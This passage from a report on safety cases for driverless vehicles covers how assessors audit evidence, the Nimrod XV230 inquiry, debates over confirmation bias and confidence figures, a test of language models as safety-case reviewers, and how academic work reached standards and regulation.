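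Only then can the assessor judge whether the argument is strong enough. The group lists six qualities to consider:

| Quality | A problem the assessor might find in the shuttle's case |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The claim is about everyone on a crossing, but no test picture shows a wheelchair user |
| Dependency | The simulation and the stopping-distance calculation use the same wrong braking figure |
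| Definition | The case covers only quiet hours, although the hospital wants a service all day |
| Directness | The company shows that its engineers followed a good process, but not how well the detector works |
| Relevance | The test results come from an earlier version of the detector |
| Robustness | The detector meets its 20-metre requirement by a few centimetres, so a dirty lens could defeat it |

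The assessor must also audit the evidence itself. If the company claims that it has dealt with every hazard, the assessor should check that claim against the hazard log. Mistakes in one document are a reason to trust the others less.

Random samples are useful for routine checks. If the assessor examines 300 of 10,000 test pictures and finds no wrong labels, the formula used for driving records gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But if only 50 of the 10,000 pictures show wheelchair users, the sample has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of them, so the assessor should check all 50. It is also worth rerunning a few important tests and trying the detector on pictures the company has never seen.

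### Searching for defeaters

A safety case may omit facts that would undermine it. The working group describes two ways an assessor can use such facts. A rebuttal contradicts a claim. If the company claims that this model of shuttle has never failed to stop for a pedestrian, a report of such a failure at another hospital would rebut the claim. An undercutting defeater challenges the reasoning without disputing the evidence. In the group's example, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph, but the road is private. Similarly, the shuttle company's braking tests might be accurate, but the fact that the shuttle was empty would undercut the argument based on them.

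The search for flaws in a safety case has no natural end, because an assessor can always imagine another exception. But two assessors who work separately can estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second assessor found half of the first one's flaws, so 10 is probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, leaving about 4. This calculation, which biologists also use to estimate animal populations, gives too low a total if both assessors notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as two people who took the same course might.

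### Recording findings and deciding what stays open

For each finding, the assessor should name the claim in doubt, explain the problem and state what evidence would resolve it. "The test pictures include no wheelchair users" is more useful to the company than "insufficient evidence".

Some findings, including the missing wheelchair users, have to be resolved before the shuttle carries anyone. Others can stay open under a restriction, such as carrying only two passengers at a time until the company has tested the brakes with a full load. A named manager at the company should accept in writing the doubts that no affordable test can remove. If the assessor accepted them, the company could later claim that the risk had been somebody else's decision.

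The final report should give the number of open findings on its first page and list the documents that the assessor actually read. Either measure could have exposed what went wrong with Britain's notorious Nimrod safety case.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the part of the fuselage where it began had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

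The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up in three stages. The original manufacturer fitted one hot duct in about 1969, British Aerospace added another in about 1979, and ten years later the company made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. Nobody drew the right lesson when a duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

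New military regulations in 2002 required a safety case for the Nimrod, which had been flying for more than 30 years. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot ducts, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and the inquiry found that it had deliberately not disclosed how much was unfinished. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team accepted the work and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

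In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had played no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. He also described the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, which is too simple because the ministry's own team made the final mistake about H73.

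The inquiry found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for three decades. Even if a fleet goes 30 years without losing an aircraft to a particular cause, the formula for driving records shows with 95% confidence only that such losses happen less than once every ten years on average. The formula also assumes that nothing changes, but the Nimrods were ageing, flying more intensively and refuelling in mid-air.

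### Why QinetiQ's independence did not help

QinetiQ had not designed the Nimrod or written its safety case, but it never clarified its own role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so nobody was clearly responsible for checking it, even though QinetiQ was called the independent adviser.

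The formal criteria for independence concern who built the system, who manages the reviewers and who pays them. They help show whether a reviewer is free to object, but reviewers also need to read the safety case to find its faults. QinetiQ learned about the work from a presentation by BAE, the company whose work it was supposed to check. The inquiry accepted that the presentation misled QinetiQ, but reading the reports was the obvious protection against that. Anyone who had counted the open hazards would have known that the case was unfinished.

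Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including audits that checked the process but not the substance. A former railway inspector had made much the same complaint to Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed shorter documents, written with the people who operate the equipment and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), and set up a new airworthiness authority. Oddly, he also recommended that the regulator own each risk case, which would make it harder for the regulator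 to judge the case as an outsider.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that even careful people will go wrong if their task is to argue that a system is safe. They will tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson uses "safety case" specifically for an argument that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that the problems she identifies resemble those that Haddon-Cave found. According to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

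The bias could affect how engineers test the shuttle. An engineer who has to support the claim that the detector finds people from 20 metres will probably photograph people on crossings, while one who has to find ways for the shuttle to hit somebody is more likely to photograph a person crouching to pick up a dropped bag. Both are honest and may take the same number of pictures, but the second engineer's pictures are much better evidence.

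Leveson would have engineers spend their effort searching for hazards, from the start of the design. Her own technique, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to:

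- fail to give the command
- give it at all
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it for too long

They then look for reasons why each dangerous case might occur. For a robotaxi's command to pull over, they would have to ask when pulling over could hurt someone. It could if a person were under the car, as in the Cruise collision. This can happen without any part breaking, so a method that covers only broken parts could easily miss it.

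Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore platforms in Britain for ten years after Piper Alpha, defends safety cases against Leveson's criticism in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but argues that the remedy is a regulator who challenges the case rigorously. He also points out that Leveson gave no source for her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered "much higher accident rates". He thinks her comparison with American nuclear submarines is unhelpful because the navy has only a few classes of submarine and can write detailed rules for them, whereas offshore platforms differ greatly and belong to many companies. Driverless shuttles, care robots and ships are at least as varied as oil platforms.

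Wilkinson is right about the accident rates, but his remedy works only if the challenge happens, and the Nimrod case passed through two organisations that should have challenged it. A hazard search alone does not settle whether the shuttle may carry passengers. Someone still has to explain why the search was thorough enough and the remaining risk acceptable, and that explanation is a safety case, whatever it is called. York's SACE method, which starts from hazardous scenarios, already combines a hazard search with a safety case to some extent. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York suggested to Haddon-Cave's inquiry that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", which gives the writer a reason to mention risks.

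### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, have tried to make the search for objections part of the safety case. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the author must record objections, called defeaters, alongside the claims, and either refute each one with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

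The method also allows only five kinds of step from one claim to the next. An author can make an abstract claim more specific, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into smaller claims, calculate it from numbers, or support it directly with evidence. Each step may need a "side claim" to justify it. For the shuttle, the author might divide "the detector finds people on crossings" into separate claims about adults, children and wheelchair users. The side claim would be that these three groups include everyone. An assessor would raise the case of someone lying on the road as a defeater for that side claim.

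Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to keep looking for defeaters until the justification is "indefeasible", which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This standard is much more demanding than completing a template, and it may be too demanding for a pedestrian detector. Nobody can list everything the detector will see, so an author can only judge that nothing important is missing. Cruise's engineers might have made the same judgement about pulling over. An author could also record several weak defeaters and refute them all, so outsiders should supply some of the defeaters.

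*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a car in which AI handles the whole task from sensing to driving. Six of the team work at Warwick's WMG and one at Wayve, a British company that develops such systems. The team says that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to check that a case covers everything relevant, and that people still struggle to handle defeaters and confirmation bias in practice.

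They solve this by dividing the argument three times. They first split it into three phases (requirements, testing and the period after deployment), then split each phase into its stages of work. They divide each stage under six headings that factories use to trace quality problems: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment. Engineers enter the results in spreadsheets, and software can draw the diagrams from these.

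For the shuttle, "measurement" during testing might prompt a question about wrongly labelled pictures, and "people" after deployment might prompt one about tired remote operators. The framework therefore helps engineers avoid forgetting a whole subject, but it cannot guarantee the completeness that Chen and colleagues want from it. Engineers could write something under every heading without thinking of a pedestrian behind an open umbrella.

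### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might prefer a single figure for how confident it should be in a case. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The claims may not be independent. In the worst case, no two of them are ever false together, so their 5% chances of being false add up to 50%. For claims with probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, the guaranteed minimum is:

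P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p₁₀)] = 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

At the other extreme, the claims are all true or all false together, and overall confidence is 95%. The same ten judgements could therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 50% to 95%. To guarantee 95%, the assessor would need to be 99.5% confident in every claim.

Two pieces of evidence for the same claim provide less assurance when their errors are dependent. If a track test and a simulation each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous braking fault, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both rely on the same wrong figure, the chance could be nearly 10%, and an assessor who multiplied the two probabilities would be far too confident.

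In a larger case with 100 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 0.6%. Few engineers would conclude that the system was almost certainly dangerous, because other safeguards often prevent a single false claim from causing harm. Researchers have proposed more sophisticated calculations, many of which use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. These can also represent backup safeguards, but somebody has to supply all the probabilities, usually from judgement.

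In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined the published techniques and the evidence for them. They knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents had usually worked through an example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than testing their techniques in controlled experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

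For now, putting numbers on confidence is more useful for finding weak points than for making the final decision. If the assessor is 99% confident in nine of the shuttle's claims and 70% confident in the tenth, the company knows to do more work on the tenth, which an overall figure would not show. Confidence in a crash rate is easier to justify, because driving records can eventually prove the rate wrong.

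### Do safety cases and their reviewers make systems safer?

Nobody has a good answer to whether safety cases work, and researchers at York have been among the frankest in saying so. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. All three have helped to develop York's methods, so they had reason to report stronger evidence if they had found it.

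The main study the York team discusses, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, combined a literature review with interviews. It identified seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, for example that they organise information better than conventional methods. But little of the literature was systematic, and the interviewees were reporting on their own practice. The York team considered accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be "little more than detailed anecdotes".

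A smaller study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found assurance cases helpful for communicating about safety but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews cannot show whether assurance cases reduce injuries.

The offshore industry should be the best place to look for an effect of safety cases on safety, since it adopted them on a known date. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the British regime. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. The findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the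 cost.

Accident figures cannot show whether safety cases reduce accidents. The offshore statistics that Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison. Major accidents are also too rare to show a trend, and equipment and management changed over the same period. These limits undermine Leveson's claim about accident rates, but they equally prevent Wilkinson from showing that safety cases lowered those rates.

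There seems to be even less evidence on how well reviewers perform. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite detailed procedures for reviewing safety cases, but these do not measure how many flaws reviewers catch. Individual failures are easier to find, though they do not show how often reviewers succeed. Two organisations accepted the Nimrod safety case, and SMIRK's reviewers did not notice that its anomaly detector was rejecting a road worker.

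A fairly cheap experiment could measure how well assessors find flaws. Researchers could plant 20 known flaws in a real safety case, give it to several experienced assessors and count how many each one found. They could then compare assessors who used the working group's procedure with assessors who used their own.

### Language models as reviewers

QinetiQ's representatives skipped the reports, but a large language model can read all of a 500-page safety case in minutes. In November 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, from York University in Toronto and the University of Ottawa, published a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them in the models' instructions and had the models review several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

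The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and sometimes gave advice too general to help the developer. The team concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not yet replace them.

The ranking is already out of date because much more capable models have since appeared. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative but still miss a flaw that leads to a death. A better test would again be to plant known flaws and count how many the models find.

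Participants at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's symposium in October 2025 opposed letting AI develop safety arguments. Using AI to review them is less risky, because a mistaken criticism wastes an hour of a human assessor's time, while a mistake in an argument written by AI stays in the safety case until someone finds it.

A model could, for example, compare every claim that a hazard is closed with the entry in the hazard log. This check would probably have exposed the state of H73. However, an assessor who receives a clean report from the model may read the case less carefully. Assessors could reduce this risk by writing down their own findings before they look at the model's. A company should also avoid using the same model to draft the case and check it, since the model may well miss the same hazard twice.

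## How academic work enters standards and regulation

Academics wrote many of the methods and standards that assessors use to judge safety cases. Their ideas can reach a regulator through a standards committee, an advisory post, a commissioned report or a training course. Universities tend to call all of this influence, even though a regulator may consult an academic and ignore the advice, or cite a paper without acting on it. Changing the wording of a rule is a stronger kind of influence, but it is much harder to demonstrate. Demonstrating it requires a dated proposal, a later rule that contains it, and some reason to think the regulator did not get the idea from someone else.

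### ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles

Simon Burton of York led the ISO/PAS 8800 project and convened its working group at ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, as he explains in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Spotlight profile* (2024). ISO published the document in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard.

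ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It applies to more than self-driving, including, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, if the carmaker gives the AI a safety requirement. The specification extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for harm without a malfunction.

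A carmaker that follows the specification starts with safety requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle, because the specification doesn't cover hazard analysis. For a stop-sign detector, one requirement would be to find signs within 80 metres. The carmaker then derives requirements for the AI and its data, tests the AI, analyses how it could fail, and plans what to do once the cars are on the road. It must also write an assurance argument, evaluate it, and re-evaluate it periodically while the cars are in use. If the AI is retrained, it is validated and approved again.

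The specification gives the carmaker no threshold for judging whether 95% of frames is good enough. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. Each company therefore has to justify its own figures.

The specification's order of work resembles that of AMLAS, which York had published almost four years earlier. The resemblance is weak evidence that the specification came from York's method, because engineers using ISO 26262 already worked from hazards to requirements to tests. An annex also works through an example of Leveson's STPA technique, so whatever Burton's influence on the group, the specification did not draw on York's work alone.

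No vehicle regulator appears to require ISO/PAS 8800. It is more likely to influence them through other standards, such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, which has an annex applying it to self-driving systems. It may not last long in its present form. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it in parts. According to the entry for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, ISO registered a new project in October for a full international standard, the first part of which will define terms and concepts.

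### UL 4600 on autonomous products

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who reconstructed the Cruise collision, began UL 4600 with Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards body. He worked on it through Edge Case Research, a company he had co-founded. He was also the company's chief executive at the time, and it sold tools and services for autonomous systems, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*.

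A panel then had to agree on the text. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) lists members from carmakers, the robotics and insurance industries, universities, government agencies and a consumer organisation. It released the draft for the panel's vote in December 2019 and published the standard the following April. According to the description of Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), the vast majority of the content stayed the same. The panel may have changed more in earlier rounds, but most of the decisions had been made by the time the public could download this draft.

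UL 4600 requires a safety case and contains a long list of things the case must consider. Koopman called it a list of "Did you think of that?" questions in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Two examples are whether a car can detect black tyre treads on a freshly laid black road and what happens if lightning strikes a moving car. The standard does not set a pass mark, an acceptable level of risk or a road test.

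ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor need not come from outside the company, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team carry out the detailed technical assessment. The company can keep the contents of the safety case private, because the assessor's report only states how far the case conforms to the standard.

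#### What American regulators did with it

In 2020, NHTSA listed UL 4600 in a notice on possible approaches to automated driving, alongside functional safety (ISO 26262) and the safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448). This was quick recognition for a new standard, but the notice did not require anyone to use it.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme called AV STEP in the Federal Register (2025). Applicants would submit an independent assessment of their safety case, and the assessor would consider whatever industry standards existed at the time. The proposal cites a book by Koopman in a footnote about rare situations that are difficult for automated cars. NHTSA also warns that there is little evidence that current methods of evaluating these cars can ensure safety. It evidently knew Koopman's work, but it did not treat any standard as proof that a car was safe.

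California provides a better test because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made safety cases compulsory in April 2026. The new rules list 14 subjects that a manufacturer's safety case must cover. Some companies wanted a narrower rule, objecting that this went beyond the usual industry definition of a safety case, including the one in the academic's standard, UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Covington.

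The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving. The department lets manufacturers choose their standards and methods but wants them to state which ones they used. A company could therefore obtain a permit citing UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800, both or neither. The regulation does adopt the idea of a safety case, but that idea is much older than UL 4600.

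UL 4600 may gain more official status elsewhere. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, has reported that China was adopting it as a national standard. That would be a success for the text, though many Chinese national standards are voluntary. In the United States, a bill on self-driving lorries would require manufacturers to have a safety case, and the publisher is promoting UL 4600 as a way to write one. The bill would create demand for the standard but would not require manufacturers to use it.

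### Describing operational design domains

The phrase "campus roads, daylight, light rain" may mean different things to the shuttle company and its assessor. Researchers at Warwick's WMG, led by Siddartha Khastgir, have worked on standard ways to describe these conditions. The results include PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023. Both divide an operational design domain into three groups of attributes:

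- **Scenery:** the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its junctions and any roadworks. For the shuttle, this would include the campus roads and crossings.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, light and communications. Here the company would state how many millimetres of rain an hour count as light rain.
- **Dynamic elements:** other traffic and the vehicle's own speed, including the shuttle's limit of 25 km/h.

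A shared list of operating conditions makes omissions easier to find. If the developer of an autonomous shuttle has left out roadworks, the assessor can ask whether the shuttle may drive through them. The developer can also use the list to choose tests. But the list does not show that the shuttle can detect heavier rain than it is allowed to drive in and stop, which needs separate evidence.

When the United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, Khastgir welcomed them in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He said that strong scientific evidence, including WMG's research, had supported decisions about their content, and that his team had worked with governments and industry on the regulation for eight years. WMG's influence is plausible because the rules use a safety case and require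 manufacturers to learn from vehicles in service, both of which academics had long advocated. But Khastgir does not identify a clause that WMG proposed. One way to confirm the influence would be to find a WMG paper submitted to the negotiators and check whether its wording appeared in the regulation.

Such a check is possible for SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation and is published by SAE International, a professional body for engineers. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) names J3016 as the source for its definitions. After companies complained that the draft definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" differed from those in J3016, the DMV changed them to match. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes a bill before Congress in January 2026 that would put SAE's levels into federal law for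 the first time. The transport department could then update the legal definitions when SAE changed its own.

J3016 probably spread more easily than UL 4600 because it supplies vocabulary, which every regulator needs. Adopting a definition also commits a regulator to much less than adopting a method for deciding whether a car is safe.

### John McDermid's appointments and the 2022 report

John McDermid, the director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, has influenced government more directly, through public appointments. The centre announced his appointment to the board of the Health and Safety Executive in June 2019 and his selection for the Department for Transport's College of Experts on 29 May 2024.

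These posts gave McDermid access to officials, but they are not evidence that he changed any rule. HSE does not approve cars. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, nine days before York announced the transport appointment, so he could not have shaped the Act through that post. He may have more influence on the detailed regulations that ministers still have to write under the Act.

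McDermid's advice on self-driving vehicles had begun earlier. In August 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government advisory unit, published *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. York says that McDermid and Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, "shaped" its recommendations. The report covered safety, privacy, fairness, data sharing, and how to explain the vehicles' decisions.

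Some of the CDEI's recommendations resemble parts of the Act. It wanted public principles for deciding how safe the vehicles should be, and the Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The CDEI also wanted companies to share safety data, and the Act gives the authorities powers to obtain information and investigate incidents.

However, in January 2022, seven months before the CDEI report, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had recommended a published safety standard, a regulator for vehicles in use and a system of incident investigation. Their work was the main basis for the Act. McDermid had also advised the Law Commission, so some of his ideas may have reached Parliament that way, but his advisory role is not evidence that he originated them.

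The CDEI's influence is easier to judge from its more distinctive ideas, which had less success. It proposed an expert committee on the ethics and safety of self-driving vehicles, which the Act does not create. It was also concerned that some groups of road users might face more risk than others. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. This minimum does not cover how the remaining risk is shared, though ministers could still address fairness in the principles. The 2022 report may have usefully strengthened support for measures already under discussion, but there is little sign that it changed the Act's main provisions.

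### Training, fellowships and demonstration projects

York's earlier programme gave tailored training to two regulatory organisations in 2022, according to the University of York's *A year in review 2022* (2022). That December, it brought together more than 40 people from 11 regulatory and standards bodies to identify shared problems. It planned more workshops for 2023.

A course can change how an official reads a safety case without changing any rule. For example, an inspector at the Vehicle Certification Agency, one of York's customers, might learn to ask who collected the images used to verify a detector. Attendance figures do not show whether officials became better at the job, but York could measure this by giving them a flawed safety case before and after the course and comparing what they find.

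The programme also appointed about 20 fellows, including Burton, and invited applications from regulators as well as companies and universities. In the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving*, Burton complains that structures in industry, particularly in standards, have become "calcified", and argues that the programme can "disrupt" them. He says that without it people would see his work as "a lone voice". He later wrote a report on regulating automated driving with McDermid in 2023, led work on ISO/PAS 8800 and took a chair at York.

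Burton's leadership of the specification is the clearest route from a York fellowship to a published standard. But he already had long experience in industry and might have led it without York. The fellowship probably affected what he contributed to the committee more than whether he joined it.

A demonstration project can also produce guidance. Mark Sujan led one on AI in healthcare, and the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors published the results as a white paper with eight principles for designing and using AI. The institute went beyond consultation by adopting the findings, but hospitals and manufacturers do not have to follow them.

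### What the York reviews show

York and its funder have published two reviews of the programme's effects, the first in December 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *We are assuring autonomy* says independent evaluators carried out the research, using 13 detailed case studies, interviews with the team, a survey of the programme's community and visits to workshops. York's page for the *AAIP Impact Report 2022* describes it as a research project that "we undertook". Both descriptions can be true if York commissioned the evaluators and published their findings, but then their independence was limited.

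The evaluation's choice of people is a bigger problem than its funding. Team members and people in the programme's community know the work best, but they are also the most likely to value it. A regulator that considered and rejected York's methods would probably not be in either group. The 13 case studies can show how an idea reached a company or a committee, but they cannot show how often this happens unless the evaluators chose them without knowing their outcomes.

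The second review covers all 26 demonstration projects, so it was not limited to the successful ones. The projects received more than £5.5 million in total, a little over £210,000 each on average. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* credits them with influencing thinking worldwide about safety assurance. York's centre wrote the review itself. The study of 22 of the projects by Preston and colleagues also came from York, but it was more informative because it looked for something that might be missing.

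The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* says that the projects "influenced changes to regulation and policy". It also reports more than 1,000 people trained, 169 peer-reviewed papers and contributions to 14 "research, regulatory and standards publications". That last total would count a paragraph in a research report the same as a clause in a regulation. A list of the 14 documents, with York's proposal beside the final wording of each, would be much better evidence of influence.

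Academic work may have entered standards through PAS 1882, a British specification published in 2021 on the data that companies should collect during vehicle trials so that others can investigate incidents. Mark Nicholson of the University of York sat on its steering group, so he had a chance to influence the text, but his membership doesn't show which requirements he proposed.

The California DMV's records are far more useful for this purpose. For example, the DMV used to require companies to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies asked it to focus on failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. The DMV agreed, explaining that the old reports had given little insight into safety, and published a new definition of disengagement. The companies' request and the DMV's explanation are also public.

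| Case | What happened | Strongest influence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Burton and ISO/PAS 8800 | He led the project, and ISO published it | Wrote a voluntary specification |
| Koopman and UL 4600 | NHTSA listed the standard; California declined to prescribe one | Regulators considered and cited his work |
| Warwick and the UN rules | WMG worked with governments during negotiations | Regulators consulted the researchers |
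| McDermid and the 2022 report | He helped to shape recommendations, some of which resemble the Act | Government consulted him |
| SAE J3016 in California | The DMV used its definitions and named the source | Changed a rule |
| Companies and disengagement reports | The DMV replaced the requirement after their comments | Changed a rule |

Neither of the two cases at the bottom is mainly academic, and industry seems to get more of the credit where the records are better. This does not prove that universities have less influence, because ideas can also spread through students and unrecorded conversations. Academics may also have helped to write J3016 or some of the companies' comments.

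### When the same people write, teach and advise

The same person may write standards, work with industry and advise government. Besides leading the ISO specification, Burton offers on his profile to help start-ups conform to safety standards and to help regulators develop ways of approving new technology. Koopman wrote most of UL 4600, ran a company in the same field and, in July 2023, advised Congress on self-driving cars. If either of them has overlooked a hazard, the company, its assessor and the regulator may all overlook it too.

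Their defenders can point out that neither man could publish a standard alone. Koopman had to persuade a panel that included potential critics, and anyone may propose a change to UL 4600 at any time. Underwriters Laboratories lets people read the standard online for free, while ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for ISO/PAS 8800. A carmaker can easily afford that, but it is enough to discourage a cyclists' group or a disability charity from checking whether the standard properly covers its members.

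An open consultation can still be unbalanced. California held three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, and the industry had requested many of the changes that followed. For example, manufacturers of self-driving lorries no longer have to submit every route they plan to use. Some of these changes were sensible, since a long list of routes would soon be out of date. But companies can pay people to read hundreds of pages of draft rules, and most pedestrians cannot. Consultation therefore protects well against an academic's private theory but less well against the interests of a whole industry.

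Rival methods provide a different protection. An assessor could check a safety case written with AMLAS against UL 4600's list to look for hazards that the template missed, and someone trained in STPA could then search for hazards separately. Different people developed these methods, and they are likely to expose different mistakes. However, AMLAS and UL 4600 both assume that a developer should begin by arguing that its product is safe, so they cannot test that assumption. Crash records and tests by outsiders are better ways to test it.

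### Whether regulators can challenge the experts

A regulator with few specialists may have to accept whatever its advisers recommend, but the American examples show that this is not inevitable. California refused to limit its rule to the industry's definition of a safety case, and NHTSA expressed doubt about the evidence behind existing methods even as it proposed to use safety cases.

But those disputes were about definitions and the general state of the evidence, and a capable official can handle them without knowing how to build a pedestrian detector. It is much harder to judge whether a company's simulated rain resembles real rain. For questions like this, the DMV can bring in outside technical reviewers under contracts that protect companies' secrets. These reviewers will often come from the same small group of experts who wrote the standards and taught the courses.

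A regulator that relied on a certificate of conformity to UL 4600 would be trusting the company's own engineers on the technical questions, because the assessor may work for the developer and concentrates on whether the safety case is complete and traceable. To judge those questions itself, the regulator would need access to the safety case and somebody able to criticise it.

York's training should help regulators ask better questions, and its 2022 workshop may also have helped by letting 11 organisations compare their problems. For an important decision, a regulator could ask a reviewer from a different tradition, such as a statistician from City St George's, to criticise York's advice. It should then publish the advice, the criticism and its reasons for the decision, with commercial secrets removed. Outsiders could see whether the regulator had challenged its advisers, and academics would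 have better evidence of their influence than a list of meetings.

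## Approval of self-driving vehicles

Universities can develop methods and train officials, but only a public authority can allow a driverless car on the road. Countries have two main ways of controlling new vehicles. European countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a new model before it goes on sale. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts afterwards if it finds a fault. In June 2026, governments from both systems agreed on the first worldwide rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require manufacturers to write a safety case.

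### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the rules on 24 June. It voted twice on the same requirements because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. The United States, China and Canada, which are not parties to that agreement, were among 13 countries that voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement.

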